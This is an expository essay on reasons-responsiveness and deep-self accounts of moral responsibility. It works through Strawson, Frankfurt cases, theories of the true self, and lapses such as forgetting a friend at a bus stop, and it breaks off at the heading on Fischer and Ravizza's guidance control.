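# Person-level control and the true self in reasons-responsiveness accounts of moral responsibility

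## What makes an action a person's own?

A person is morally responsible for an action when they are a fitting target of praise, blame, or attitudes such as resentment or gratitude for it. This differs from responsibility as duty, as when people say that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one. It also differs from merely causing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but blame may be out of place if they had no reason to expect it. It is difficult to say what must be true of a person and an action for praise or blame to fit. One long-standing answer is that the action must be the person's own.

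Suppose Tom tells his old friend Ruth at a dinner that nobody at the table has ever really liked her. In one version, he says it out of spite, having waited all evening for an opening. In another, he has a temperature of 40 degrees, hardly knows where he is, and remembers nothing the next day. In a third, he is several days into a manic episode, sleepless and elated, and is saying whatever comes into his head to everybody. The remark may hurt as much in each case, but only the spiteful one plainly reveals something about Tom. The feverish remark shows that he is ill. The manic one is harder to place because it is fluent and aimed at her, and she may wonder afterwards whether the illness produced the thought or merely removed whatever had kept him from voicing it.

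### Resentment, and the pleas that soften it

Much recent work on responsibility starts from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962). It begins with the feelings people have when they deal with one another, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt. Strawson called these feelings reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show. If someone accidentally treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it in contempt, but the contempt would cause a kind and degree of resentment that the accident would not. This resentment reflects a demand that others show us some regard. People who make the same demand on behalf of a third party feel indignation when it is not met, and people who see that they have failed to meet it themselves feel guilt.

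The word "fitting" matters in the definition of moral responsibility because resentment may fit a person whom nobody happens to resent, just as fear fits a dangerous animal whether or not anyone is afraid of it. Some critics think Strawson overlooked this, and that his account puts a community's habits of blame beyond criticism simply because they are its habits. R. Jay Wallace, who works in Strawson's tradition, replies that the practice of blaming inherently involves a commitment to fairness, which people can use to correct the practice from within.

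Strawson learned most from the pleas that people offer against resentment. Tom might say that he meant the remark as a joke and didn't know Ruth had just fallen out with half the table. Someone who offers a plea of this type ("He didn't know", "He was pushed", "They left him no alternative") is asking Ruth to drop her resentment at this one remark, not to change her view of Tom or what she may expect of him. Someone who says "He's only a child" is asking her to stop demanding regard from him at all. Gary Watson later gave the two types of plea their standard names, excuses and exemptions. To offer an excuse is to grant that the person is a responsible agent but deny that this act, or this aspect of it, was really theirs to answer for. To offer an exemption is to deny that the person is a responsible agent, either now or in general.

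Strawson thought that people tend to slide into what he called the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt. They see him as someone to manage, treat or train. They may feel pity or fear, even some kinds of love, but they can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. People can also take this attitude towards healthy adults, as a rest from the strains of involvement, but nobody can keep it up for long.

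The fever and the mania are hard to place in this scheme. Strawson briefly treated "He wasn't himself" as an exemption, in a minor subgroup with great strain and post-hypnotic suggestion, and said the phrase deserves to be taken seriously even though it is logically comic. Murphy and Washington (2022), in *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, class a short manic episode as an excuse. They discuss an example from Benjamin Kozuch and Michael McKenna in which Jane, overwhelmed by an anxiety disorder, says something cruel to a co-worker. If she truly could not help it, she has an excuse. But she remains a moral agent with a "moral residue" to discharge, and she owes an apology once she has regained control. Tom would also owe Ruth an apology when his episode passed, whereas a person in chronic psychosis might owe nothing. That seems right about the aftermath. But during the episode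 Ruth can achieve little by demanding regard from Tom, which is a reason to group the case as Strawson did, and "a temporary exemption that leaves a duty to make amends" would describe it about as well. Murphy and Washington are firmer that a diagnosis alone does not settle the matter either way, because people with the same diagnosis differ widely in what they can understand and control.

Strawson's stated subject was determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every event, including choices. He argued that its truth would not show that everyone who causes an injury was ignorant or pushed, or that everyone is deranged, since abnormality cannot be the universal condition. Paul Russell objected that the deranged may be exempt from responsibility because of an incapacity, not because they are rare, and that everyone could logically have such an incapacity. Strawson's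 followers therefore need to say which capacity a responsible agent has and an exempt one lacks, though the objection does not show that determinism exempts anybody.

### Two faces of responsibility, or three

Even when neither excuse nor exemption applies, blame can amount to different things. Susan Wolf argued that tracing a bad act to the agent's "real self" gives only a superficial verdict, because a traumatic childhood may have made that self what it is. Watson replied in 1996 that learning where someone stands on questions of value is not superficial. He called this kind of responsibility attributability, meaning that the action reflects on who the person is. He conceded to Wolf that people also make demands on one another and respond adversely to those who don't meet them. This is accountability, and it raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. In *The Good, the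 Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy states Watson's test for accountability as whether others may fairly impose sanctions on the person for the action.

Depending on how Tom came to be spiteful, his spite may be his own even if Ruth cannot fairly hold him accountable for it. Say he grew up in squalor, among people who routinely spoke with contempt, and this made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to acquire any respect for the standard Ruth now applies. His contempt still shows what he thinks of her, and she would be foolish to ignore it. But it is much less clear whether she may fairly hold him to a demand that he had so little chance of learning to respect, and Watson thought that blame of the accountability kind might have to soften in such a case.

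In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker argued for a third conception of responsibility, answerability, which concerns a person's judgement about what was worth doing. We ask about this judgement when we ask for their reasons. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, we respond to a person's character in attributability, to their judgement in answerability and to their regard for others in accountability, so an agent may be open to only some of these responses. Shoemaker had earlier argued that many adults with a mild intellectual disability are accountable without being responsible in the attributability sense, because they can be brought to see that they have hurt somebody even though they may not grasp the moral concepts involved. Murphy and Washington doubt that accountability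 can be separated so cleanly from attributability in such cases. A man may see that he has made someone cry but have no idea why, and then holding him to account looks unjust as well.

Others reject this division. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper that reuses its title, defends a single kind of moral responsibility, which she identifies with answerability. She and T. M. Scanlon are among the philosophers called attributionists, who hold that people can be held accountable for any action that reflects their own evaluative attitudes. On their view, Tom's upbringing explains his contempt but doesn't make it any less contemptuous. Much of this disagreement depends on what blame is. If blame is a sort of penalty, fairness seems to require that its target had a decent chance of avoiding it. But if it is closer to a protest, real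 ill will on Tom's part may be enough to justify Ruth in blaming him.

### Jones and Black

Most philosophers long accepted the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done something else instead. Everyday defences such as "I had no choice" appear to rest on this principle (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020). Frankfurt set out to show that it is false in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He argued that it seems plausible because of cases like coercion and hypnosis, in which the same circumstance both makes the act unavoidable and brings it about. He tried to describe a case in which a circumstance makes the act unavoidable without bringing it about.

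In his examples a man named Jones decides, for reasons of his own, to do something. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. What should we say about his responsibility? Frankfurt thought it depends on what moved him, and he described several Joneses:

- Jones₁ always does what he has once decided, whatever the cost. The threat has no effect on him, so he is responsible. But it has not taken away his alternatives either, and the principle survives.
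- Jones₂ panics. He forgets his earlier decision and acts from terror alone, so he is not responsible for the act, though he may still be responsible for having made the decision.
- Jones₃ takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it. As it happens he acts solely on the reasons he already had. Frankfurt holds him fully responsible.

Jones₃ looks like a counterexample to the principle, but a defender can say that he was still free to defy the threat and accept the penalty. So Frankfurt built a case without that option. Black wants Jones₄ to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He watches for a sign of what Jones₄ is about to decide, such as a facial twitch that has always come before one choice and never before the other. If the sign points the wrong way, Black will make sure that Jones₄ decides and acts as Black wishes. Frankfurt lets the reader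 choose the means, which could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis, direct manipulation of the brain, or whatever else the reader's theory counts as removing the ability to do otherwise. Jones₄ then decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Jones₄ could not have done anything else. But he would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there, so it would be odd to excuse him because of Black. Frankfurt proposed replacing the principle with the claim that a person is not morally responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

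Critics soon raised a dilemma about the sign. If it shows that earlier causes have settled what Jones₄ will do, then anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible, and the example begs the question against them. If nothing has settled it, Jones₄ may still be able to choose otherwise. A related reply, which the lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call the flicker of freedom, is that whether the sign appears may have been open to Jones₄, which would give him a slight alternative. Philosophers have built more elaborate cases to avoid these objections, and the debate continues. Frankfurt replied more modestly in 2006 that his main purpose had been to show that making an action unavoidable is not the same as bringing it about.

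This point survives the objections, and it proved to be the influential one. Suppose someone like Black had been listening at the dinner, ready to force Tom to say the words if he held back. When Tom speaks from spite, Ruth cares about what actually produced the remark and has no reason to care about Black. Determinism may still threaten responsibility, because someone could insist that the actual causes of a responsible act must leave room for chance or for some special power of the agent. But the point led philosophers to focus less on what else a person could have done and more on what produced the action.

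There are two main views of what that source has to be like. According to deep-self theories, an action is a person's own when it expresses the part of their psychology that represents them, such as what they value or care about. According to reasons-responsiveness theories, it is their own when the faculty that produced it was able to recognise reasons and act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the control that such a faculty gives "guidance control". Both kinds of theory count an action done from spite as the person's own, and neither counts one done in delirium. They may differ on the manic remark. Perhaps Tom has privately despised Ruth for years, so that the words express an attitude he really holds, but in his present state no reason for keeping quiet, however strong, would have had any effect on him. The theories also differ on addiction, in more than one way.

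Watson's two faces of responsibility are attributability and accountability. Self-expression can be paired with the first and responsiveness with the second, since it seems unfair to hold people to demands they could not have recognised or met, but attributionists would reject this pairing. In *Responsibility and the shallow self*, Reis-Dennis (2017) denies that blame needs self-expression at all, arguing that anger and resentment can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the agent's deep self or quality of will.

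### Persons and their parts

"Self" and "faculty" both leave it unclear whether the subject is a whole human being or something inside one. Suppose a woman sees an old friend across a railway station and recognises him. A neuroscientist may say that the fusiform gyrus, a region of her brain, recognises faces, but only the woman can be pleased, wave, or hide behind a newspaper. A statement is person-level if it is true of the whole person, who wants, decides and leads a life, and subpersonal if it concerns some part of the brain or mind. Daniel Dennett introduced this distinction in 1969. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers still disagree about how the two kinds of description relate, and some think it is simply a mistake to say that part of a brain recognises anything.

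Philosophers also disagree about what makes a state the person's own. One candidate is conscious awareness, but this seems too strict, because most people believe that oranges are not green without ever having thought about it. Another is integration, meaning roughly that the state guides what the person does. The choice of criterion affects blame. Someone who sincerely defends anti-racist views may still sort faces and words according to a racial stereotype. That bias can count as the person's own if integration is enough, but not if the person must be aware of it and endorse it.

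A subpersonal explanation of an action does not by itself excuse it. Tom's spiteful remark and his feverish one both had causes in his brain, and Ruth could not tell from a complete account of the neurons alone which of the two she had heard. She wants to know whether Tom, the man she has known for years, could take in that he was hurting her and stop because of it. Fischer and Ravizza ask their question about a "mechanism", the process that actually leads to the action. Their standard example is ordinary deliberation, which is something a person does, although the word "mechanism" suggests a part of the brain.

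## Which parts of a mind speak for the person?

The simplest account of an action's source is that an action is mine if my own desire caused it. If I knock a man over because I want to, the act is mine, but if somebody shoves me into him, it isn't. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, attribute a view of this kind to Thomas Hobbes and other early compatibilists, who thought that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. They also point out a problem with it, which is that a kleptomaniac acts on her own desire to steal, yet may say with some justice that the desire has nothing to do with her. Deep-self theorists still look for an inner source, but in a smaller part of the person's psychology. They often say that this part "speaks for" the person, and they need to explain what that means without the metaphor.

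Two cases show how theories of the deep self differ. One is Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to resist it, and always gives in. The other is a dieter who, after a heart attack, promised her family that she would change how she eats. She still thinks the promise was a good one as she cuts herself a second slice of cake. She likes cake but has no irresistible craving for it. Most people would excuse the addict, at least partly, and feel that the dieter is fully to blame. A theory of the deep self should explain why, but the earlier theories have great difficulty doing so.

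### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's answer, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Watson reprinted the essay in *Free Will* (1982) beside his own rival account and raised objections to both.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. People have many of these at once, and Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the one that moves a person all the way to action. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, but who doesn't want to take it at all. This doctor wants a new desire without wanting a new will. Another man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that actually moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition,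 and he thinks that having such volitions is what makes someone a person. He calls a creature without them a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and an adult might be one too, even if he reasons well about how to get what he wants, if he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt argues that by siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the desire for the drug, so he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his. A wanton addict might have the same conflicting desires but would have no preference about which one moved him. Frankfurt's willing addict has the same irresistible craving but is delighted with it and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, since he would take the drug whatever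 he wanted his will to be. But he takes it freely, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and so he may be morally responsible.

The willing addict resembles Jones₄, with the addiction in Black's place. However, Black never had to intervene, while the addiction is one of the causes of what the addict does. Gorman (2022) offers a plainer version in *Demystifying the Deep Self View*. Someone loves doing something so much that she would never consider giving it up, and then also develops a compulsion to do it. It would be strange to stop praising or blaming her for it because of the compulsion.

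On Frankfurt's view, an action expresses the self when the person acts on a desire that they want to be moved by. The unwilling addict's drug-taking fails this test. Frankfurt says that the addict does not act of his own free will, and later deep-self theorists have generally concluded that he is not responsible. The dieter fails the test too, which is a problem for the view. She wants to be moved by her desire to keep her promise, but she acts on a different desire.

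It is also unclear where second-order desires get their authority. If one of my desires can be alien to me, why not a desire about my desires? Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, which makes it harder to see why these should speak for the person. A third-order desire in favour of the second-order one would raise the same question again, and so on. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that a decisive commitment ends it without cutting it off arbitrarily. A man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to work can properly say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson objected that higher-order desires are simply more desires, and that a person could be as wanton about them as about any others unless he identified with them. Frankfurt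 had set out to explain identification by means of higher-order desires, but he now needed identification to explain why those desires counted. This seems a fair criticism of the 1971 essay, and much of the later work on the deep self tries to find a stopping place that needs no further endorsement.

### Values and policies

Watson tried to identify the part of the mind that speaks for the person by distinguishing between wanting something and valuing it. In *Free Agency* (1975), he contrasts Hume's and Plato's pictures of practical reason, using decision theory to illustrate them. Suppose an agent gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, works out how likely each action is to bring it about, and picks the action with the best expected result. For Hume, the numbers come from the agent's desires, and reason is only used to calculate. For Plato, the numbers also come from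 reason, because reasoning includes judging what is worth having, and such a judgement can itself move a person to act. Watson calls the source of these judgements the valuational system, and whatever actually moves the person the motivational system. An action is fully the person's own when the two systems agree. When they conflict, the person's own will prevents them from getting what they most value.

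This deals with the regress fairly well. If someone asks the addict why he wants to be sober, he can talk about his children or his health rather than another desire. But people can also be estranged from their judgements. The philosopher Chandra Sripada, adapting an example of Watson's, describes a man whose puritanical upbringing has taught him that sexual pleasure is sinful. He may still think so when he is calm and sober, although the judgement reflects his upbringing more than anything he holds dear. Sripada doubts that any list of good conditions for judging, such as having no false beliefs or making no mistakes in reasoning, would guarantee that the man's judgement was really his own.

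Michael Bratman, an American philosopher best known for his work on planning, gives a larger role to decisions, because judgements of value often don't settle how much weight to give different things. A woman may think a life in music and a life in medicine equally worth living and still have to decide how much weight to give each. Bratman thinks people do this by adopting policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons. As Gorman explains the theory, a person identifies with a desire when she has decided to treat it as a reason and is satisfied with that decision. She is satisfied if the decision doesn't conflict with her other standing decisions and policies, so satisfaction isn't a further attitude that would itself need backing. Bratman later required that she still be satisfied when the time comes to act. He took from David Velleman the worry that someone might be so detached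 when making a plan that breaking it would be as much her own act as keeping it. Bratman meant the theory as an account of identification and deliberately set responsibility aside. Gorman treats it as a theory of when actions are attributable to people.

Neither account distinguishes the addict from the dieter, because both people judge that they should abstain and, we can suppose, both have a policy of giving their appetites no weight. If the dieter had told herself that birthdays don't count, she would have had a policy that allowed the second slice, but then she would have relaxed her resolution rather than given in.

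The objection from weakness of will is that people often act against their better judgement and are normally responsible for it. Zhang, in *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, gives the example of a woman with a stomach ulcer who loves spicy food, resolves to avoid it, and then freely puts too much red pepper in her dinner. Gorman thinks the early theorists confused the fairly modest conditions for an action to be somebody's at all with the much higher standard of governing oneself well. A dieter who gives in and eats cake governs herself badly, but the action is still hers. Readers who hear that she is "alienated" from it will reasonably conclude that alienation is no excuse, since they give in to temptation too and expect others to judge them for it.

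### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing, like everyone around him, that he ought to turn Jim in. When two slave hunters question him, he finds that he can't do it, and he lies to send them away. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call this inverse akrasia. The person acts against their own better judgement, as in ordinary akrasia, but the action is right and the judgement is wrong. Huck seems to deserve a good deal of praise, but if his reflective judgement speaks for him, the lie that saved Jim was not really his. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* explains why such cases seem to favour theories on which people may have values and cares that they have never endorsed or even noticed. Huck's action is better evidence of what he truly cares about than his misguided judgement is.

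Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that no single faculty represents a person. On their "whole self" theory, people deserve more praise or blame for an act the better its motives are integrated into their personality as a whole. Beliefs and desires are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with other deep ones, whether they come from reason or from appetite. An act can therefore represent a person to a greater or lesser degree. Below some threshold of integration, it may not represent them at all, and then we would do better to attribute it, in a phrase that Reis-Dennis quotes, to "circumstances, a drug, or a nefarious neurosurgeon".

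This theory finally gives different verdicts on the dieter and the addict. The dieter's fondness for cake conflicts with her promise, but it probably fits with much else about her, such as her pleasure in cooking and in long meals with friends. The unwilling addict's craving conflicts with nearly everything he cares about. But this contrast depends on the details of the cases. After twenty years of use, an addict's friendships, habits and livelihood may all revolve around the drug, and his craving may be much better integrated than the dieter's fondness for cake. The theory would then imply that he is more blameworthy than she is, however much he hated his life.

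Reis-Dennis doubts that blame depends on integration in this way. He describes two men who steal credit card numbers from restaurant customers. One never thinks about it. The other is struck every time by the hardship he is about to cause the owners and their staff, and steals the numbers anyway. The first may be the worse man, but the second may deserve the harsher response because he stole despite recognizing the suffering. Similarly, Huck's inner struggle might make his lie more admirable. Arpaly and Schroeder say that integration matters only when other things are equal, and they could reply that the second thief has a more vivid idea of the harm he is doing, which would be a reason to blame him more however divided he is.

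### What a person cares about

Sripada's self-expression account (2016) identifies the deep self with a person's cares. Most desires serve other desires. A student wants to catch a bus in order to get to a chemistry class, which she needs for her medical degree, and she wants the degree because she cares about relieving suffering. Her care comes at the end of the chain. Reis-Dennis quotes Sripada's description of cares as "a complex syndrome of motivational, commitmental, evaluative, and affective dispositions". This means that someone who cares about a thing:

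- wants it for its own sake,
- wants to go on caring about it,
- tends to judge it good, and
- has feelings that rise and fall with its fortunes.

The second of these distinguishes cares from ordinary desires. I might be indifferent to a pill that would remove my liking for one brand of tea, but I could not be indifferent to one that would remove my concern for my brother. Even if I had good reasons for taking it, I would feel a loss.

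Whether something is a care depends on how it works in the person's mind, not on what they believe about it, so people can be wrong about their own deep selves. The puritan may have misread his own reactions, and may care about pleasing his family and his church but not about chastity.

On this account, an action expresses a care when the care pushes in favour of the action during the process that produces it. Being one of the action's causes isn't enough. A father whose son is missing in Afghanistan worries until he has a headache, and takes an aspirin. In one sense he takes it because he loves his son, but taking it doesn't express that love. The process need not involve deliberation, or even awareness. Sripada describes a film director who cares only about his own success and feels nothing but jealousy when his adoring son wins the prize the director had expected to win. The director never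 chose to be jealous, but the jealousy expresses what he cares about, and Sripada holds him responsible for it. Huck's lie likewise expresses his care for Jim.

Sripada can account for weakness of will because, on his view, cares can conflict, some cares can be bad, and an action only needs to express one of them. The dieter cares about her health and her family. But she may also be self-indulgent, or care too little about her own future, and these flaws are part of who she is, even if a small part. Eating the second slice expresses them. In a true compulsion, by contrast, the action expresses no part of the self.

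The addict is a harder case than this suggests. Drugs bring pleasure, and he presumably cares about pleasure, as most people do, so his action seems to express a care too. Sripada replies that the addict's priorities show otherwise, since his health and the people he loves matter far more to him than a temporary high. But the dieter could say the same about her heart and her family. If one small care makes her action her own, it should do the same for him, and if his priorities excuse him, it is hard to see why hers don't excuse her. The best reply may be that the craving would move the addict even if the drug gave him nothing he cared about, whereas the dieter eats the cake because it is nice. That may well be true of some addicts but is unlikely to be true of all, and relapse after long abstinence is especially hard to classify.

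| Theory | What speaks for the person | Unwilling addict | Weak-willed dieter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Desires about which desire should move one | Not his own act | Not her own act |
| Watson | Judgements about what is worth doing | Not his own act | Not her own act |
| Bratman, as Gorman applies him | Policies about which desires to treat as reasons | Not his own act | Not her own act |
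| Arpaly and Schroeder | The whole personality, by degrees | His own only slightly, or not at all | Largely her own |
| Sripada | Cares | Not his own, if the craving draws on no care | Her own, through a flaw |

### Whims and neglect

Faraci and Shoemaker list two other kinds of action that people seem to be responsible for although no deep self appears to govern them. One is the whim, as when a woman decides on the spur of the moment to go to an amusement park and can say only that the idea just came to her. Frankfurt could point out that a person may still endorse an unreflective act. He says that some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without forethought or struggle. Sripada suspects that there is usually a care in the background, perhaps for company or for new experiences, which made the idea attractive without her noticing. That is plausible for the amusement park, but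 it is easy to find some care behind almost anything a person does. A theorist who thinks a background care is enough to make a whim the person's own will therefore find it difficult to deny the same of an addict's actions.

The other kind is negligence. A young father goes to a club with his friends and misses his baby daughter's birthday. We blame him for not caring about her, but the absence of a care cannot motivate anyone to do anything. Sripada appeals instead to the father's priorities. The father ranks parties far above his daughter, and this ranking helps explain where he spent the evening. This is a good answer for a man with a settled ranking of that kind, but it is less clear what to say about people who rank everything correctly and still forget.

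### Is the self only a metaphor?

Some critics think the whole project depends on a figure of speech. Terence Penelhum complained in 1971 that a man who says a desire is not his own can only mean that he would rather not be governed by it. The statement is literally false, since the desire exists and is nobody else's, and Penelhum called using it literally "moral trickery". Richard Moran argues that a desire that really belonged to no one would not exist. Schroeder and Arpaly suggest that in a culture that prizes self-control and increasingly treats lapses as medical problems, people who have simply chosen badly may come to experience their choice as an intrusion.

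Gorman defends deep-self theorists in general against these critics. One reply develops Frankfurt's comparison between desires and bodily movements. When my eyelid twitches, nobody else is twitching it, but it doesn't follow that I am, and nobody accuses me of moral trickery for saying so. The same might be true of some desires. Gorman also takes seriously what people with certain conditions say about themselves. Josh Hanagarne, who has Tourette's syndrome, thought of it as a parasite and named it Misty. Abi Flynn, who has misophonia, a condition in which harmless repetitive sounds cause acute distress and an urge to lash out, compared it to being possessed by a demon. Most people would be making excuses if they talked like this about their own lapses, so they tend to assume that others are too. Gorman thinks that prejudice against people with mental disorders makes this tendency worse, and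 that people with these disorders lack better words partly because others have shaped the vocabulary. Their testimony could still be mistaken, but it is evidence that a theory of agency should explain.

Gorman then defines the self without the metaphor, as whatever belongs to the agent rather than to the agent's circumstances. The boundary between the two doesn't have to be the edge of the body. Suppose my elbow itches badly and someone promises to give $100 to famine relief if I don't scratch it. The itch is in my body, but for the purpose of judging how I behave, it is part of the situation I have to deal with, like a flight of stairs. Gorman suggests that an urge from which a person is wholly alienated is also part of that person's circumstances.

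On this analysis, a type of mental state is "internal", or on the agent's side, if a person moved by a state of that type always approves, at least a little, of being so moved. A person approves if they see some point in acting on the motive, or would if they thought about it at the time. They don't have to judge the action good or justified. Gorman argues that Frankfurt's volitions, Watson's values, Bratman's policies and Sripada's cares all guarantee this approval, which would explain why each looked like a good candidate for the deep self.

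The dieter sees something good in eating the cake, so her action is her own. Whether the addict's action is his own depends on whether he sees anything good in taking the drug, and addicts will differ on this. Some may be wholly alienated from their craving, while others hate what the drug has done to them but still think the high is wonderful. Gorman adds that people may be alienated from an urge but still partly responsible for how they manage it. Asking whether people approve of their motives also won't identify everyone who deserves an excuse. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually experience their compulsions as alien, but some people with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, a separate diagnosis, think that a careful person should check the oven over and over. They approve of their motive, so any excuse they have must rest on something else, such as what they are in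 a position to know.

This answers the charge of metaphor, but it leaves a much less impressive self than some people hoped for. Arpaly imagines a woman, Lynn, who discovers that she is a lesbian and would much rather not be. A sympathetic professor would tell her to accept who she is, while the philosophical literature seems to imply that her desires aren't truly hers. Gorman replies with Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's distinction between two senses of "deep self". One concerns authenticity, and Lynn's desires may be as authentic as anything about her. The other concerns which states have the authority to make an action hers, and only this sense matters for responsibility. When ordinary people talk about someone's true self, they may often mean the first.

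Reis-Dennis also separates everyday talk about the self from responsibility. A man who is nervous on a first date acts macho and insults the woman he is with. He wasn't being himself, and she might give him a second chance if she learned this, but she can still be hurt and angry about what he said. This case doesn't threaten Gorman's view, since the man presumably saw some value in showing off. Reis-Dennis has other cases that are harder for Gorman to accommodate.

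### Blaming someone for a lapse

Johnny has agreed to collect his friend Camila from the bus stop. That morning she calls to say she is taking an earlier bus because a snowstorm is forecast. Just after the call, Johnny learns that a relative has had a medical emergency, and he spends the day on the phone to his family. The storm never comes, so nothing reminds him of the change. He forgets, and Camila is left waiting in the cold. Reis-Dennis thinks Camila's anger at Johnny can be fitting even after she hears the whole story, and that he owes her an apology. Yet Johnny cares about her and is horrified when he realises what he has done. The lapse seems to reveal nothing about him except that he was liable to forget this one thing in these very unusual circumstances.

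The lapse may express Johnny's concern for his relative, as a deep-self theorist might say, but that concern is not wrong, and it would be odd to blame him on that basis. Reis-Dennis also describes a version without an emergency, in which a colleague sends Johnny a link to a mildly amusing video and he watches one video after another and loses track of the time. Angela Smith, the attributionist, holds that what people notice and remember generally reflects their judgements about what matters. Reis-Dennis replies that a string of trivial distractions need not reflect any judgement of even passing importance.

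So the theorist must either say that Johnny is not to blame or insist that he cares less about Camila than he should. Reis-Dennis thinks the second option may be even worse than the first. People decide whom to trust and keep as friends partly by what actions reveal about character. If Camila believed that every blameworthy lapse revealed a defect, she would think worse of Johnny than he deserves. Reis-Dennis proposes instead that blame responds to what happens between people, such as one friend stranding another, and only sometimes to the state of mind behind it. In support, he points to luck. If two people drive home equally drunk and only one injures a pedestrian, we feel very differently about them, although their states of mind were equally bad.

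His other examples vary in strength. A student called Bill drinks until he nearly has alcohol poisoning, then goes on a racist and sexist rant that expresses nothing he endorses or has ever dwelt on. His friends can accept this and still be angry, but part of their anger may be about his decision to drink so much. Blair Walsh, an American football player, missed an easy kick that lost his team a play-off game in the 2015 season, and said he deserved the blame. His team-mates might well have been upset with him, but it would be odd for them to resent him as if he had wronged them. An accountant makes a slip despite double-checking thoroughly, and a colleague loses her job. Her anger is easy to understand, but it is less obviously fitting, given how careful the accountant was.

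Johnny's case is the most convincing, but it still raises the question of why he is to blame. If someone had slashed his tyres, Camila would have been just as cold and he would not have been to blame. Reis-Dennis accepts this, and says that a procedure for telling the two cases apart would require a new theory of responsibility. One obvious difference is that Johnny was able to remember. He could have written the new time on his hand or set an alarm when he put down the phone, but he could have done nothing about a vandal. If that is why he is to blame, his blameworthiness depends on a capacity he failed to use, not on anything the failure expressed. Deep-self theorists who claim only to explain attributability could accept this fairly easily, but they would have to allow that Johnny is accountable for something that isn't attributable to him in their sense.

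### Responsibility for one's own self

Zhang does not discuss Reis-Dennis, but Zhang's position is compatible with the example of Johnny and still gives the deep self a role. On this view, a person can be accountable for a wrong that does not express their deep self, but only if they have a deep self and are responsible for having it. Zhang offers this only as a necessary condition, whereas earlier theorists tried to say exactly when a person is responsible.

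In this theory, a person's deep self shows mainly in what they deeply value. To value something deeply, a person must judge it good, want it for the reasons that make it seem good, and have feelings that respond to it. Valuing it in this way must also help make them who they are in some area of life. Someone who regularly eats ice cream sandwiches because he thinks they're delicious does not yet value them deeply, though a true connoisseur might. A person may have a deep self in morality but not in art, or the reverse.

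Nobody is born with such values, and in the dissertation *Your Self is Deeper Than You Think*, Zhang (2023) asks how people come to have them. One way to become responsible for one's deep self is through aspiration, which means actively working to acquire values one thinks worth having. People who have never done this can also be responsible if they had the ability and opportunity to do it and their failure to use them was their own doing. At some point in their lives, they must have had an unimpeded chance to develop and exercise the ability. Zhang says that this involves, among other things, a stable home, education, affordable health care and a just society. Taken strictly, this condition would excuse almost everyone, since few people have ever lived in a just society. Zhang says more cautiously that someone who never had the chance is at least less to blame.

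Zhang illustrates the condition with triplets, adapting a case of Susan Wolf's. Their father is a brutal dictator who has thoroughly indoctrinated them, and all three grow up to do evil wholeheartedly. One brother could question his values but rarely encounters any others. The second brother never developed the ability to question his. Their sister has the ability, works constantly with foreigners, and can see that they live by different values, but she never thinks about the difference. Zhang holds that only the sister is fully blameworthy. Most deep-self theorists would have to treat the three alike, since they all act from values they fully accept. Wolf's own remedy was to require that the deep self be sane, meaning able to tell right from wrong.

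The dieter fits Zhang's account easily. She has had ordinary chances to shape her own values, so she can be accountable for the second slice even if it expresses nothing deep about her. The same is true of Johnny. But the unwilling addict may have had those chances too, and may have used them better than most. His hatred of the addiction could come from years of honest work on himself. Zhang also requires that people who act responsibly retain the ability to draw on their deep selves to regulate what they do, and the addict's excuse, if any, must rest on this requirement. The dieter seems to have kept this ability, while the addict seems to have lost it where his drug is concerned. Zhang does not say how to tell whether a person was unable to hold back or simply didn't.

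## When does a mechanism respond to reasons?

A person who couldn't hold back may do exactly the same thing as a person who could have but didn't. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza try to tell them apart by asking what each would have done if the reasons had been different. For example, two men may take a drug, though one would have refused it if his daughter had walked in and the other would have taken it whatever happened. Fischer and Ravizza build their theory of moral responsibility on comparisons of this kind.

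### Guidance control

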